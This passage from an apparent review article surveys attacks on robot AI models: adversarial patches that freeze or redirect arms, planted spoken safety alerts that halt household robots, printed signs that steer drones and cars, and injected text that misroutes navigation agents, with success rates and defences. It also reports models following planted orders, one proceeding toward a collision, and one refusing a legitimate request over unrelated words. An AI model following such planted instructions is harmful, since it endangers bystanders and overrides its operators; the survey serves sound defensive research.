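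The altered image has to work whatever the user asks. The researchers therefore alternated between searching for rewordings of the instruction that made the model hardest to freeze and searching for image changes that froze it despite those rewordings. They then tested the image with instructions they had not used in the search.

The share of altered images that left the model consistently paralysed was 95.4% for OpenVLA, 73.3% for SpatialVLA and 59.8% for π0, an average of 76.2%. Random noise froze OpenVLA 8.3% of the time and never froze the other two. The attack on SpatialVLA almost never worked when pixel values could change by only one level out of 255.

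The 76.2% is a hijacking rate because the attackers chose freezing as the output, so it is not comparable with DURA's failure rates. Han and colleagues still list *FreezeVLA* in their table of failure rates, using the four OpenVLA figures that the original paper gives for paralysed images.

Freezing the arm has a practical advantage for an attacker. A patch that makes the arm lurch may also move a camera mounted on it, and the new view can spoil the attack, whereas a frozen arm's camera keeps the same view. However, the researchers tested only in simulation, where nothing else in the room was likely to change the image.

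### From a chosen movement to a chosen result

Attackers can also reach these models through the instruction. In *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models* (2025), Jones, Robey and colleagues tested whether added text could elicit particular low-level movements. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in those tests, text added once at the start could make OpenVLA perform chosen movements and sustain them over many steps as the camera image changed. Control here means the precision of the attack. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) covers text, images and mismatches between them, but its text attacks aim to cause undesired actions in general.

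Puthumanaillam and colleagues object that controlling a robot's movements is not enough to control what it achieves. To put a bowl on a plate, an arm has to reach, grasp, lift, carry, align and release, in that order, so repeating one chosen movement will not work. The attacker also has to cope with images that depend on the arm's earlier movements.

They therefore scored a text attack by where the objects ended up. The attacker could alter the instruction slightly but could not mention the new goal, and the altered text still had to read as the user's command. An attack succeeded only if the attacker's result came about and the user's did not. On seven of nine models, more than 90% of attacks succeeded, with an average change of 3.4 characters. On OpenVLA, the user's task failed in 94.6% of runs and the attacker's result came about in 93.2%, so nearly every failure produced the result the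 attacker wanted.

This is the strongest evidence of hijacking among the attacks on robot arms, though the conditions favoured the attacker. The attacker could test many texts in the same scene from the same starting position. The researchers also kept only cases where the model could complete both tasks when asked plainly. A printed patch usually has to work across many scenes and tasks without further adjustment.

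Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, describe a kind of control that falls between dictating a single movement and dictating a final result. Their attack is targeted only with respect to the object. The attacker chooses which object the arm will mishandle by placing the same patch beneath it, but does not choose how the arm mishandles it. They write that "Overall task failure alone does not establish object-level selectivity," and report that moving the patch changes which object is affected.

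### Patches under harder conditions

Most later work has concentrated on making disruption practical. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compute a patch that breaks the match between the image and the instruction inside the model, without knowing the model's architecture or the type of robot. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) seeks one patch that works on many models. Despite the title, its patch is tuned to increase errors rather than to make the robot follow a particular command.

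The near-perfect results for UADA and TMA depended on access to a lot of data. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) let the attacker see only the first few images of a run. (These are a different Wang and Han from those in the original study.) With 30 images and a short search, average failure rates in LIBERO were about 59% for UADA, 56% for UPA and 55% for TMA, so the targeted and untargeted attacks caused failure about equally often. The researchers' own attack, which distracts the model from the objects named in the instruction and makes the arm's path curve more sharply, reached 81%.

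They also counted delay, which plain failure rates ignore. A failed run scores 1, and a completed run scores the share of its spare time that the attack used up:

delay score = (steps under attack − normal steps) ÷ (step limit + 1 − normal steps)

With only ten images, UADA made just 12.0% of the long tasks fail, but its average score with delay included was 73.3%, so the runs that succeeded must have lost about 70% of their spare time on average. The patch wasted much of the robot's effort, though it would look nearly useless if judged by failure rate alone.

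This team's trials on a physical arm are more informative than the original 43% because they include runs without the patch. A printed patch 18 cm across cut the success rate from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger between bowls. Each figure comes from 50 trials.

The disturbance can also be a three-dimensional object. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a patterned ball with a radius of 3 cm. They tuned the pattern with black-box access to make the arm fail, leave its path and keep reversing direction. Across 13 simulated tasks, the ball cut the success rates of two models, Pi0 and RDT, by an average of 31 to 40 percentage points. In cluttered scenes, it cut success from about 35% to about 2%, so clutter did not increase the ball's effect in percentage points. On a real two-armed robot, RDT's success rate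 fell from 43.2% to 17.6% and Pi0's from 60.2% to 28.4%. The paper reports that 81–82% of the simulated effect carried over to the real robot.

Yang and colleagues compared the patterned ball with no ball, so their result doesn't show how much effect a plain ball would have had. This matters because *One Patch, Many Policies* found that some models perform badly when any unfamiliar object is present. A random patch cut the success rate of one model, FastWAM, from 95.5% to 62.3%, and the best optimised patch cut it to 32.5%, so just over half the damage came from the mere presence of a patch. Another model, LaWAM, fell only from 99.0% to 92.3% with the random patch, but to about 37% with the optimised one.

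### What people would notice

The patches in the original study are small and brightly coloured, and anyone glancing at the table could spot one. Some of them look like the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenVLA learned from too few kinds of robot and came to rely on what their arms look like.

DURA's patches are meant to pass as ordinary objects. On six automatic measures of image quality, they came closer to the unaltered scene than the patches from UADA, UPA and TMA. Han and colleagues did not ask people whether they noticed the patches. Larger white-box patches caused more failures, with 77% of runs failing when the patch covered 2% of the image and 99% when it covered 5%.

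People may notice the arm's strange behaviour before they notice the patch. Under UPA, the arm moved chaotically and its hand sometimes left the camera's view. UADA is designed to cause the largest errors, on the grounds that large movements are more likely to be dangerous. Wang and colleagues also saw erratic movements on the real arm and considered them a serious risk to people nearby, although they give no count of collisions.

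For robot arms, disruption can be more dangerous than hijacking. Most of the targeted patches were only meant to keep the arm still, whereas the untargeted ones could make it swing into somebody. An erratic arm is easy to notice, and an operator might reach the stop button, but *FreezeVLA* points out that a frozen arm can pass for one that is on standby or has finished its task, which delays help. It also gives examples where stillness itself does harm, such as an interrupted operation or a vehicle that stops suddenly. Stopping a robot with a spoken warning raises the same concern.

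### Cleaning the image

The simplest defences slightly alter every camera image before the model sees it, to disrupt the patch's pattern, but they have helped little. Wang and colleagues tested four older defences against their original patches, and most failed to stop the attack. Against the attack computed from a run's first images, JPEG compression lowered the average failure rate only from 81.0% to 79.2%, and blurring lowered it to 80.2%.

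DURA gave similar results. OpenVLA still failed 90% of its runs under the heaviest JPEG compression, and at least 98% under added noise or reduced colour depth. Han and colleagues found that attack precision mostly stayed close to its undefended level. The heaviest compression reduced precision the most, but disrupting the attacker's control did not necessarily restore the arm's ability to complete its original task.

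Defences that look for the patch do better. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the model's attention, the internal weights that show which parts of the image it uses. A patch attracts attention, but so do the gripper and the object it is holding. RECLAIM therefore discounts attention that the known position of the arm can explain, much as Wang and colleagues had suggested using the arm's structure to reject false joints. It then tries local edits on the remaining suspicious areas. It keeps an edit if the model's attention moves elsewhere, and it prefers edits that make the model more certain of its next movement. It rechecks its choices as the arm moves.

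UADA patches reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 0%. RECLAIM restored it to 52.9%, compared with 40.8% for an older patch-removal method. With the same settings, RECLAIM's success rate ranged from 38.3% to 54.6% across four attacks. The unpatched model in the original study succeeded 76.5% of the time, so much of the damage probably remains, although the two set-ups may differ. RECLAIM takes about half a second per control step.

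RECLAIM's preference for certainty might be a weakness against hijacking. An untargeted patch may make the model less certain about what to do, but TMA's loss rewards certainty about the attacker's movement, so removing a TMA patch could make the model less certain. RECLAIM gives attention more weight than certainty, which should limit the problem, but its results measure how many tasks were completed, not how often the arm made the attacker's movement.

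Xu and colleagues defend against patches by retraining the part of the model that processes images so that it represents patched and clean scenes similarly. *CertVLA* (2026) proposes a certified defence against physical visual attacks, meaning one with a mathematical guarantee under stated assumptions.

This image cleaning would not catch an altered instruction. To counter altered instructions, Puthumanaillam and colleagues tried correcting the text before it reached the model. Spell-checking cut their attack's success on one model from 95.1% to 31.8%, and replacing each instruction with the nearest command from an approved list cut it to 7.4%. The list preserved 94.2% of the model's normal success, but it works only if someone can list the robot's jobs in advance.

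## Spoken safety warnings that stop a robot

The attack in *FreezeVLA* requires a specially computed image to freeze a robot arm. A spoken warning can have the same effect, because people want robots to stop when somebody shouts. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes an arm that halts when its speech recogniser detects the word "stop" and stays still until the user says "okay". The recogniser detected both words in every trial. This is a sensible safety feature, but it also allows a spoken word to disable the arm.

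Researchers use the term "semantic denial of service" for attacks that exploit this kind of caution. The system works as designed, but a false or harmless signal makes it stop. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) used the term for attacks on overly cautious self-driving software. It reported nine such weaknesses in three open-source driving planners, all exploitable by an attacker who could only place ordinary objects, such as cardboard boxes, near the road. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) applied the same idea to the filters that screen requests to chatbots. With white-box access to one such filter, Llama Guard 3, they found strings of about 30 characters that made it block over 97% of harmless requests.

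In April 2026, Steinberg and Gal extended the idea to household robots controlled by language models. They wanted to disrupt the robot's work rather than give it a new task.

### A false alert in the transcript

The robot was simulated. For each decision, the model received a computer-generated photograph of a room from the robot's height, the operator's instructions and a written transcript of what the microphone had supposedly picked up. It chose one of about 25 actions, such as picking something up, stopping, alerting a person or acknowledging a message.

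The attacker added a safety alert of a few words to the transcript. Some of the 15 alerts ordered the robot to halt, and others reported a hazard. All were in plain English or Chinese, so the attacker needed no access to the model's internals.

Steinberg and Gal tested four models: Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They also varied whether the alert appeared in the audio log as the words of an unknown speaker, in the same log with the speaker labeled as the verified operator, or in the operator's typed message. Alerts in the audio log caused a halt in 8.1–14.1% of trials, compared with 2.2–4.4% for the same words in the typed message. Steinberg and Gal think the models treated the log as a sensor reading and gave it extra weight.

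The study lists seven defensive prompts, but one is an ordinary set of instructions for a home assistant and serves as the baseline. Of the other six, the sceptical prompt described the model's audio logs as unreliable and forbade it to act on them. Another instructed it to obey only registered voices, and a third to wait for three consistent alerts within five seconds. The remaining three instructed it to check the alert against the camera image, to slow down and consult the operator instead of halting, or to work through four written checks before stopping.

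### Counting stops and lost actions

The first measure is the share of attacked trials that end in a hard stop. The second, the disruption success rate, also counts responses that leave the robot running but don't advance its task:

disruption success rate = (hard stops + needless alerts to a person + acknowledgements and waits) ÷ attacked trials

Every hard stop is also a disruption, so the disruption rate can't be lower than the hard-stop rate. The difference between the two rates matters to an attacker who would be satisfied with any lost action.

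Models also stall without an attack, so the disruption rate needs a control:

net disruption = disruption rate with the alert − disruption rate without it

This correction makes little difference for hard stops, because the undefended models halted in fewer than 0.5% of control trials. It matters more for acknowledgements, as the results for Qwen3-VL will show.

Across the full set of alerts, a single alert stopped the undefended models in 9.6–40.4% of trials, depending on the model. Most of the higher rates below come from the five or six most effective alerts, so they apply to an attacker who already knows which alerts work well.

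### Why different alerts work better than repeated ones

Steinberg and Gal compared a single alert with the same alert repeated and with several different alerts. The table shows the share of trials that ended in a hard stop.

| Model | One alert | Same alert three times | Three different alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 74.2% | 80.0% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 64.6% | 59.4% | 95.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | 38.3% | 29.2% | 79.2% |
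| Qwen3-VL | 70.0% | 43.3% | 90.0% |

Repeating the same alert helped a little on Gemini but made things worse on the other three models. Using different alerts helped on all four, though on Gemini the second alert added only about 3 percentage points and nearly all of the gain came with the third.

Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different alerts as corroboration, so two apparently independent warnings look like a real emergency when one alone might be a mistake. Engineers design safety systems on the same principle, but here the transcript doesn't show that all the warnings have the same source.

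A simpler explanation is that several different alerts are more likely to include one that the model is sensitive to. To test this, Steinberg and Gal compared pairs of orders to halt with pairs made up of one order and one hazard report. Two orders stopped the robot in 28.0% of trials and the mixed pair in 31.3%, even though single hazard reports were much weaker than single orders (5.2% against 19.5%). If each alert were simply a separate chance to trigger a stop, the expected rates would be:

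two orders: 1 − (1 − 0.195)² ≈ 35%

order and hazard: 1 − (1 − 0.195)(1 − 0.052) ≈ 24%

The mixed pair did better than this prediction and the two orders did worse, which fits the corroboration hypothesis, provided the single-alert rates come from comparable trials. The models' written reasons cited at least two kinds of signal in 63.0% of stops after two different alerts and 46.1% after a repeated one, but this is weaker evidence because a model that has just read two different warnings is likely to mention both. Steinberg and Gal say that confirming the mechanism would require looking inside the models.

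They also tested whether safety training causes the problem, using a version of Qwen3-VL with weights edited to remove its safety alignment. It halted about as often as the original (14.5% against 13.8%). They conclude that the models stop mainly because of a tendency to follow instructions, which safety training reinforces but doesn't create. However, this kind of edit targets the refusal of harmful requests, and a model could lose that behaviour but still halt at a warning.

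### What the sceptical prompt costs

The next table compares the ordinary and sceptical prompts, using the five most effective alerts. The disruption figures include hard stops, and disruptions in the control trials have not been subtracted.

| Model | Hard stops, ordinary prompt | Disruption, ordinary prompt | Hard stops, sceptical prompt | Disruption, sceptical prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71.0% | 77.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
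| GPT-5-Nano | 70.4% | 70.4% | 1.7% | 26.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 45.0% | 45.0% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 84.0% | 96.0% | 10.0% | 98.0% |

On Qwen3-VL, the sceptical prompt cut hard stops from 84% to 10%, but 98% of attacked trials were still disrupted in some way. In 88% of trials, the model acknowledged the alert and explained that it would not act on it, instead of getting on with the task. Steinberg and Gal conclude that defences change the form of the disruption but don't prevent it. This fits Qwen3-VL but not Gemini, where total disruption fell from 77% to 5%.

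Under the sceptical prompt, Qwen3-VL's net disruption was only 31.5 percentage points, which implies that the robot failed to advance its task in about two-thirds of control trials, where there was no alert. Under the ordinary prompt, net disruption was about 61 points. The sceptical prompt therefore seems to have halved the attack's effect while making the robot much less useful when nobody was attacking it. The exact baseline is uncertain because Steinberg and Gal also report that Qwen3-VL gave acknowledgements in only 5–25% of control trials.

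The measure also makes some of the other defences look worse than they are. Prompting the model to consult the operator cut Gemini's hard stops to 12%, but total disruption was 53%, largely because the score counts alerting a person as disruption, even though the prompt asked for this. Waiting for three alerts gave the lowest average rate of hard stops, 9.1%, but these trials seem to have used one alert at a time, which is the easiest case for that rule.

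The more serious problem with the sceptical prompt is that it makes the robot ignore most genuine warnings. Under it, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards, and GPT-5-Nano responded to just 0.6%. If a false alert and a true one produce the same transcript in the same scene, the model cannot tell them apart, so an instruction that makes it ignore one will make it ignore the other equally often. To distinguish them, the robot needs evidence from outside the transcript.

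These results come from simulated decisions by small or mid-sized models, and Steinberg and Gal tested only defences written into the prompt. Larger models face a similar trade-off when they watch for danger themselves. In *PaSBench-Video*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 740 videos, some of which led up to an accident. Models that gave more correct and timely warnings also tended to raise more false alarms on safe videos (correlation 0.64). Nobody was attacking these models, so the result supports the trade-off but doesn't show how larger models would handle a planted alert.

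### Checking the warning and the speaker

Asking the model to check the alert against the camera image cut hard stops to 10–28% on three of the models, but raised them from 45% to 71% on InternVL3.5. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) suggests one reason. Its tests used pairs of construction images in which a worker stood either near an excavator or safely outside its operating zone. InternVL3.5 labelled all 710 images as hazards, so it would probably confirm a false alert too.

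Qwen3-VL-32B has a related weakness. In one example from *SAVeS* (2026), adding a "DANGER" sticker to a safe scene made it refuse a task it had correctly accepted before. Some dangers are also invisible to a camera. Reports of an overheating motor stopped the robot in 10.9% of trials and reports of a spill in only 2.4%, probably because the camera could show that there was no spill. A temperature sensor could show whether the motor was overheating, but the model had no access to one.

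The robot could also check who is speaking. Prompting the model to respond only to registered voices worked badly, and Qwen3-VL still halted in 94% of trials. The model received only text, so it had no voice to check. Steinberg and Gal therefore recommend authenticating the speaker before or during transcription.

Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a survey of agents that listen (by yet another Wang), set out what such a check involves. From a sound x in context c, the system estimates the speaker ŝ and the person or device addressed, d̂. A policy P then decides whether that speaker may request the operation u:

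â = P(ŝ, d̂, u, c)

Security fails if the system grants permission (â = 1) when the true speaker and addressee do not justify it. A recording or synthetic voice can make the system misidentify the speaker, while a conversation between bystanders can make it misidentify the addressee. Wang and colleagues found that existing defences mostly handle these problems separately. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), which studies commands hidden in background sound, proposes separating the audio sources and verifying them.

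Even a perfect voice check can't block false warnings from unregistered speakers without also blocking real ones. A visitor who sees a child's hand in the machinery should be able to trigger an emergency stop, but a policy that accepts only registered voices would shut them out. If the policy lets anyone request a stop, an attacker who gives a false warning is acting within their permissions. Authentication therefore suits commands to start or change a task much better than warnings to stop.

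Industrial safety systems avoid the problem by keeping the language model out of the decision. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a humanoid that stops when someone presses an emergency button or breaks a light beam around its work area. It can't restart until an operator resets it by hand. Anyone can still stop this robot without good reason, but only in person. Such a system can protect people near the robot, so the designer can give spoken warnings less weight, although it won't detect every hazard that a person might call out.

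### A frozen robot, a false alarm and a slow one

Steinberg and Gal consider the hard stop the easiest disruption to detect. As with a frozen arm, detection depends on whether anyone expects the robot to be moving. When a spoken warning causes the stop, the model at least records that it chose to stop and why, whereas a frozen vision-language-action model may leave no explanation.

A false alarm brings a person to the scene, so someone notices it immediately. That person may still not recognise it as an attack, and many false alarms could teach people to ignore the robot. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this "cry wolf" effect, in which operators respond more slowly or less often to alarms they have stopped trusting. The evidence is mixed. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both high-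 and low-reliability warnings.

The acknowledgement loop is the hardest to spot from across the room, because the robot keeps responding and merely gets less done. It is also the mildest, unless the alerts keep coming. If each acknowledgement costs one action, then

share of actions lost = share of steps with an alert × chance that an alert causes an acknowledgement

If an alert comes every tenth step and the model has an 88% chance of acknowledging it, the robot loses about 9% of its actions. The disruption success rate counts each lost action the same as a halt that lasts until somebody restarts the robot. The loop should be easy to find in the logs because the model's acknowledgements are written there. A monitor that counts them could catch a loop that a person watching the robot would miss.

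Longer exposure may worsen the problem. In four-turn conversations with the sceptical prompt, hard stops stayed at or below 16.5% on every model, but 31–79% of attacked turns still ended in disruption. These figures don't subtract the rates from the control trials either.

### Why not just unplug it?

Someone close enough to play a sound to the robot could usually block its path or unplug it instead. Steinberg and Gal concede that their attack requires the same access as these simpler methods, whether through a nearby speaker or a compromised network. When the attacker is in a room with a single robot, the attack offers little advantage over them, although a sound works from a distance and may look like an honest mistake.

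An attacker might not have to be in the room. If many robots send their audio to a shared speech service, anyone who can alter its transcripts could stop all of them remotely. Real products have weaknesses that make this plausible. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) found that the chat software on the Unitree G1 connects to an outside server without verifying the server's identity. He judged that an attacker could intercept and change the traffic, but did not try it.

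But remote access often gives an attacker much more than the transcript. In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) found flaws in the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, that could give an intruder full control of it, who would then not need false warnings. The remote version of the attack matters mainly when someone can change what the robot hears but can't control it directly.

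In 2017, a 15-second television advert ended with a spoken question that set off Google Home speakers in viewers' homes (Price, 2017, *Watching Burger King’s Newest Ad Puts Your Privacy in Jeopardy*). A false safety alert could reach thousands of household robots in the same way, without any break-in, and nobody at the television studio could unplug them.

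## Signs and messages that redirect drones, cars and mobile robots

A false alarm can stop a robot, but an attacker who wants to send it to a particular place has to influence its next move. If the robot can read, a sign may be enough. Delivery robots need to read door numbers and self-driving cars need to obey road closure signs, but anyone with a printer can make a misleading sign and place it in view of their cameras.

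Unlike an adversarial patch, a sign works through the meaning of its words. The attacker doesn't have to compute anything, and the same sign may work on any model that understands the language.

### Signs that steer drones and cars

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested signs on three tasks. In the landing task, a drone's model looked at a picture of two roofs, one crowded and one empty, and chose where to land. In the driving task, the model saw the views from a car's six cameras and chose an action, such as braking or turning left. In the tracking task, the model decided whether a car seen from above was the police car the drone was looking for. The attacker put a sign on the crowded roof, in the street or on the wrong car.

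This attacker knew the system's standing instructions and could send the model test images, but had no access to its internals. An attack succeeded if the model gave the exact answer the attacker had chosen.

The researchers found the wording by having another language model suggest short phrases, then suggest more based on how well the first ones worked. An automatic search tested combinations of phrases and colours and favoured those that worked across many images, since an attacker can't know exactly what the camera will see. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer. The figures for scenes with no sign are from the new images.

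| Task | Model | No sign | Sign, images used to design it | Sign, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Landing | InternVL | 21.9% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Driving | InternVL | 33.1% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking | InternVL | 15.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

(The paper's introduction and the university's press account, UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, both give 95.5% for tracking, but the results tables don't contain that figure.)

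The landing results are weaker evidence of control than they seem because the model had only two roofs to choose from. The only wrong answer was the attacker's roof, so every disruption also counted as a hijack. A sign that only made the model guess would succeed about half the time, which is roughly the success rate against InternVL on new images. Tracking has the same problem because it is a yes-or-no question. Driving is a better test because the attacker wanted one particular command out of several, and GPT-4o gave it 82% of the time.

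Wording mattered more than appearance. In the tracking task with GPT-4o, well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded 86.5% of the time, while poorly chosen words failed every time, even in the best colours. But appearance still made a large difference in the landing task, where good wording alone succeeded 25.5% of the time with GPT-4o and optimising the colours as well raised this to 72.8%. The researchers don't fully understand why, according to UC Santa Cruz. An attacker can therefore target a robot that reads without computing a pattern, but a plain sign may be much less reliable than one with optimised colours.

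Burbano and colleagues also tried a computed patch in the landing task. The patch raised the rate of wrong landings from 0% to 10% when it covered 5.5% of the image, and to 40% when it covered 64%. They used a third model, LLaVA, for this test, so the comparison with signs is only suggestive.

### From answers to movements

In a physical test, Burbano and colleagues parked one small robotic car in front of another, so the second car's model should have told it to stop. They put a printed sign either on the parked car or beside it. GPT-4o told the second car to go ahead in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the parked car, 92.5% with the sign beside it and 4.3% without a sign. The rates for InternVL, in the same order, were 54.3%, 42.1% and 17.4%. These rates measure dangerous commands, not collisions, because they come from photographs taken by the car's camera under varied lighting.

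In one case, GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that moving forward could cause a collision, but then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe and output the command to proceed.

The researchers also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, where the picture changed as the drone moved. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but when the debris-covered roof had a sign, it landed there in 92% of runs.

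Most of the actions the attacker wanted were dangerous. A drone landing on a crowded roof or a car driving into pedestrians could kill somebody, whereas a drone following the wrong car would mostly waste the search. Bystanders could easily read the signs but might not recognise them as an attack, because a notice saying something is safe looks ordinary. The researchers also made working signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which many passers-by in an English-speaking city would not understand.

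### Giving orders and giving false information

Plain text was much less effective in the tests reported in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* by Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that classified prompt injections. They gave agents an explicit instruction and put a conflicting one in small white text in the corner of the image. In one comparison of seven models, misleading text swayed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most susceptible, in 11.5% of cases, GPT-4o in 8% and GPT-5 in none. Most of the models could read the text well enough to follow it, but they usually didn't.

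The small lettering and the lack of any search for better wording may explain part of the gap. Most of Chang and colleagues' figures also come from an agent that edits pictures, not from a robot. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's plan was closer to the planted goal than to the user's, which is a looser standard than requiring the agent to carry out the planted goal.

But the tasks also differ in whether the agent receives conflicting orders. In the landing task, the user asks for a safe roof and the sign gives a false answer, so the drone can follow the sign without disobeying anyone. The agents tested by Chang and colleagues had to choose which of two orders to obey. The researchers criticise earlier work, including *CHAI*, for testing whether a model misjudges a scene when the harder question is whose instructions it will follow.

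The simulated kitchen robots described earlier offer some support for this explanation. When Nagaraja and colleagues planted an order without a reason, as if the robot had read it from a notice, the robot completed 20% of the attacker's actions. When the notice gave a plausible safety reason, the robot completed 70%. It also completed 70% when the text imitated its own command format, so a false reason isn't the only effective method. Each figure comes from five runs.

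A robot can't ignore all signs, because some are true and important. In a demonstration by Chang and colleagues, a robot arm running on GPT-4o ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint and picked up the painted toy. In another, which involved no attacker, it refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained words about stopping.

Simple filters run into the same problem. When Chang and colleagues removed all embedded instructions from the images given to their picture editor, they blocked every message, helpful or misleading. They did better by using one model call to list the text in the scene, a second to judge whether the agent should follow it, and a third to make the plan. This let through less than 6% of the misleading messages and at least 80% of the helpful ones.

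In a repeat of the landing attack, their system rejected the sign because its camera showed people on the roof. But a camera can't always show that a sign is false, just as it can't show that a report of an overheating motor is false.

### Wrong routes without a chosen destination

*PINA* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an average attack success rate of 87.5% against navigation agents. The attacker tried to keep the agent from its destination or make its route worse, and never chose an alternative destination. The rate therefore measures disruption rather than hijacking, and doesn't show whether an attacker could control where the agent goes.

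The attack adds text to the agent's input. The attacker can't see inside the agent, but revises the text over several rounds using a simulator that behaves similarly. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it made the mission fail, which they judged by a large drop in SPL, a score that gives full credit only for reaching the destination by the shortest route.

The 87.5% is the average of 75% for an indoor agent and 100% for an outdoor one. The outdoor agent always completed its task without an attack, and the researchers counted any deviation the planted text caused as a complete failure. That makes the 100% less impressive, especially since a simple injection with no optimisation succeeded 62.5% of the time.

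The indoor agent performed poorly even before the attack. With GPT-3.5, its SPL fell from 14.3 out of 100 to 3.6, while its average navigation error barely changed (from 8.49 to 8.76). With GPT-4, SPL fell from 20 to 5.6. All the indoor success rates in the main comparison are multiples of one-sixteenth, allowing for rounding, so each attack may have been tested on only 16 cases.

The attacker didn't ask for any specific dangerous action, although a drone that strays from its route could hurt someone. A bystander would see the drone take the wrong route but not the text that caused it.

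Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) had earlier used the word "hijacking" for something similar in *A Study on Prompt Injection Attack Against LLM-Integrated Mobile Robotic Systems*. They had a simulated robot running on GPT-4o look for a red can, and the attacker could alter the human operator's instructions and the robot's sensor data. Some planted instructions were obviously harmful, such as driving into a wall. Others, which they labelled "goal hijacking", sounded sensible but conflicted with the task, such as turning away from the can.

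GPT-4o flagged none of the sensible-sounding instructions as attacks without a defensive prompt, and 13–54% of them with one. The researchers recorded whether the robot found the can, ran out of time or crashed, but not whether it did what the attacker had asked. Their results therefore show that such instructions are hard to detect, but don't give a hijacking rate.

### Furniture that changes a robot's route

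*Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) measured whether the robot reached the attacker's destination. The attack recolours the surface of a large object, such as a sofa or cabinet, with a wordless pattern computed to influence HAMT, an agent that follows written directions through three-dimensional scans of real homes. The attacker needs white-box access to the agent and a scan of the building, but doesn't need to know the user's instructions.

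The researchers tried to make the agent either stop at the object or follow a chosen route to a place at least three metres from where the user had sent it. They moved the agent to the object, then let it continue by itself. The table gives results for R2R and RxR, two sets of directions that the researchers had not used to compute the patterns. The last three rows are for the route attack.

| Outcome | R2R, normal | R2R, attacked | RxR, normal | RxR, attacked |
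|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the object (stop attack) | 1.0% | 76.0% | 14.2% | 25.2% |
| Ends at the attacker's destination | 3.7% | 21.6% | 5.5% | 20.5% |
| Reaches that destination at any point | 11.4% | 38.5% | 35.4% | 78.7% |
| Reaches the user's destination | 82.4% | 53.9% | 59.1% | 25.6% |

On R2R, the route attack gave the attacker some control over where the agent went, but it was better at causing failure. Under attack, the agent missed the user's destination in 46% of runs, up from about 18%. It ended at the attacker's destination in only 21.6%, so in at least 24% of runs it reached neither destination.

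On R2R, making the agent stop was much easier than steering it, presumably because stopping takes one decision and following a route takes several. This pattern didn't hold on RxR, where the stop attack added just 11 percentage points. RxR's routes are longer, and Yang and colleagues think the agent had learned not to stop after only a few steps. The route attack often steered the agent through the attacker's destination, but the agent then kept walking.

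The kitchen robot's difficulty with longer goals depended on how the planted text reached it. When Nagaraja and colleagues presented the text as a notice, the robot completed 63% of the attacker's actions for the two-action goal but only 15% for the four-action goal. When they put the text in the task description, the figures were 57% and 45%. The system's planner received the task description and could build the attacker's goal into its plan, while only the part that chose the next action received the notice.

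Yang and colleagues used harmless destinations and ran all their tests in simulation. People might notice the altered furniture, since the attack could shift each colour value by up to 30% of its full range, but the researchers didn't test whether they would. Stronger colour changes generally worked better, so an attacker would have to give up some concealment to gain more control.

### Labels, speech and imaginary obstacles

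In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested text and sound attacks on a simulated robot running ROS 2, a common software system for robots. The robot reads its orders from labels on objects and passes the text to a language model, which chooses where to drive. An attack succeeded if the robot went to zone B instead of zone A, a harmless change. The attacker could alter a label but couldn't see inside the model.

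Dorzhiev wrote three versions of the planted text and ran each 100 times on five models. Llama-3.3-70B and the much smaller Gemma-3n-E4B went to the wrong zone every time. Llama-3-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B always resisted the version that openly told them to disregard their orders, but always followed the two that imitated system messages or prompt formatting. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the three versions in 99%, 93% and 61% of runs. With the third version, another 15% of runs timed out and counted as failed attacks.

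The number of runs makes the evidence look broader than it is. Repeating the same sentence with the model's randomness turned down mostly tests whether the model gives the same answer again, so the results cover only 15 combinations of model and text. The robot also had no separate user whose order it could check. An attacker able to replace the label could write the other zone on it, and the robot would obey without any prompt injection.

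Dorzhiev used five computer-generated images of text for the camera tests. The reading software transcribed the planted instructions even when the image was blurred. These tests recorded whether a filter blocked the text, but not where the robot drove. The filter blocked the original attack texts. In a separate test of 19 reworded or disguised versions, the text got past the filter and made the model choose the wrong zone in 10.2% of trials. Only two of the versions did this. Three others also got past the filter, but the model didn't follow them.

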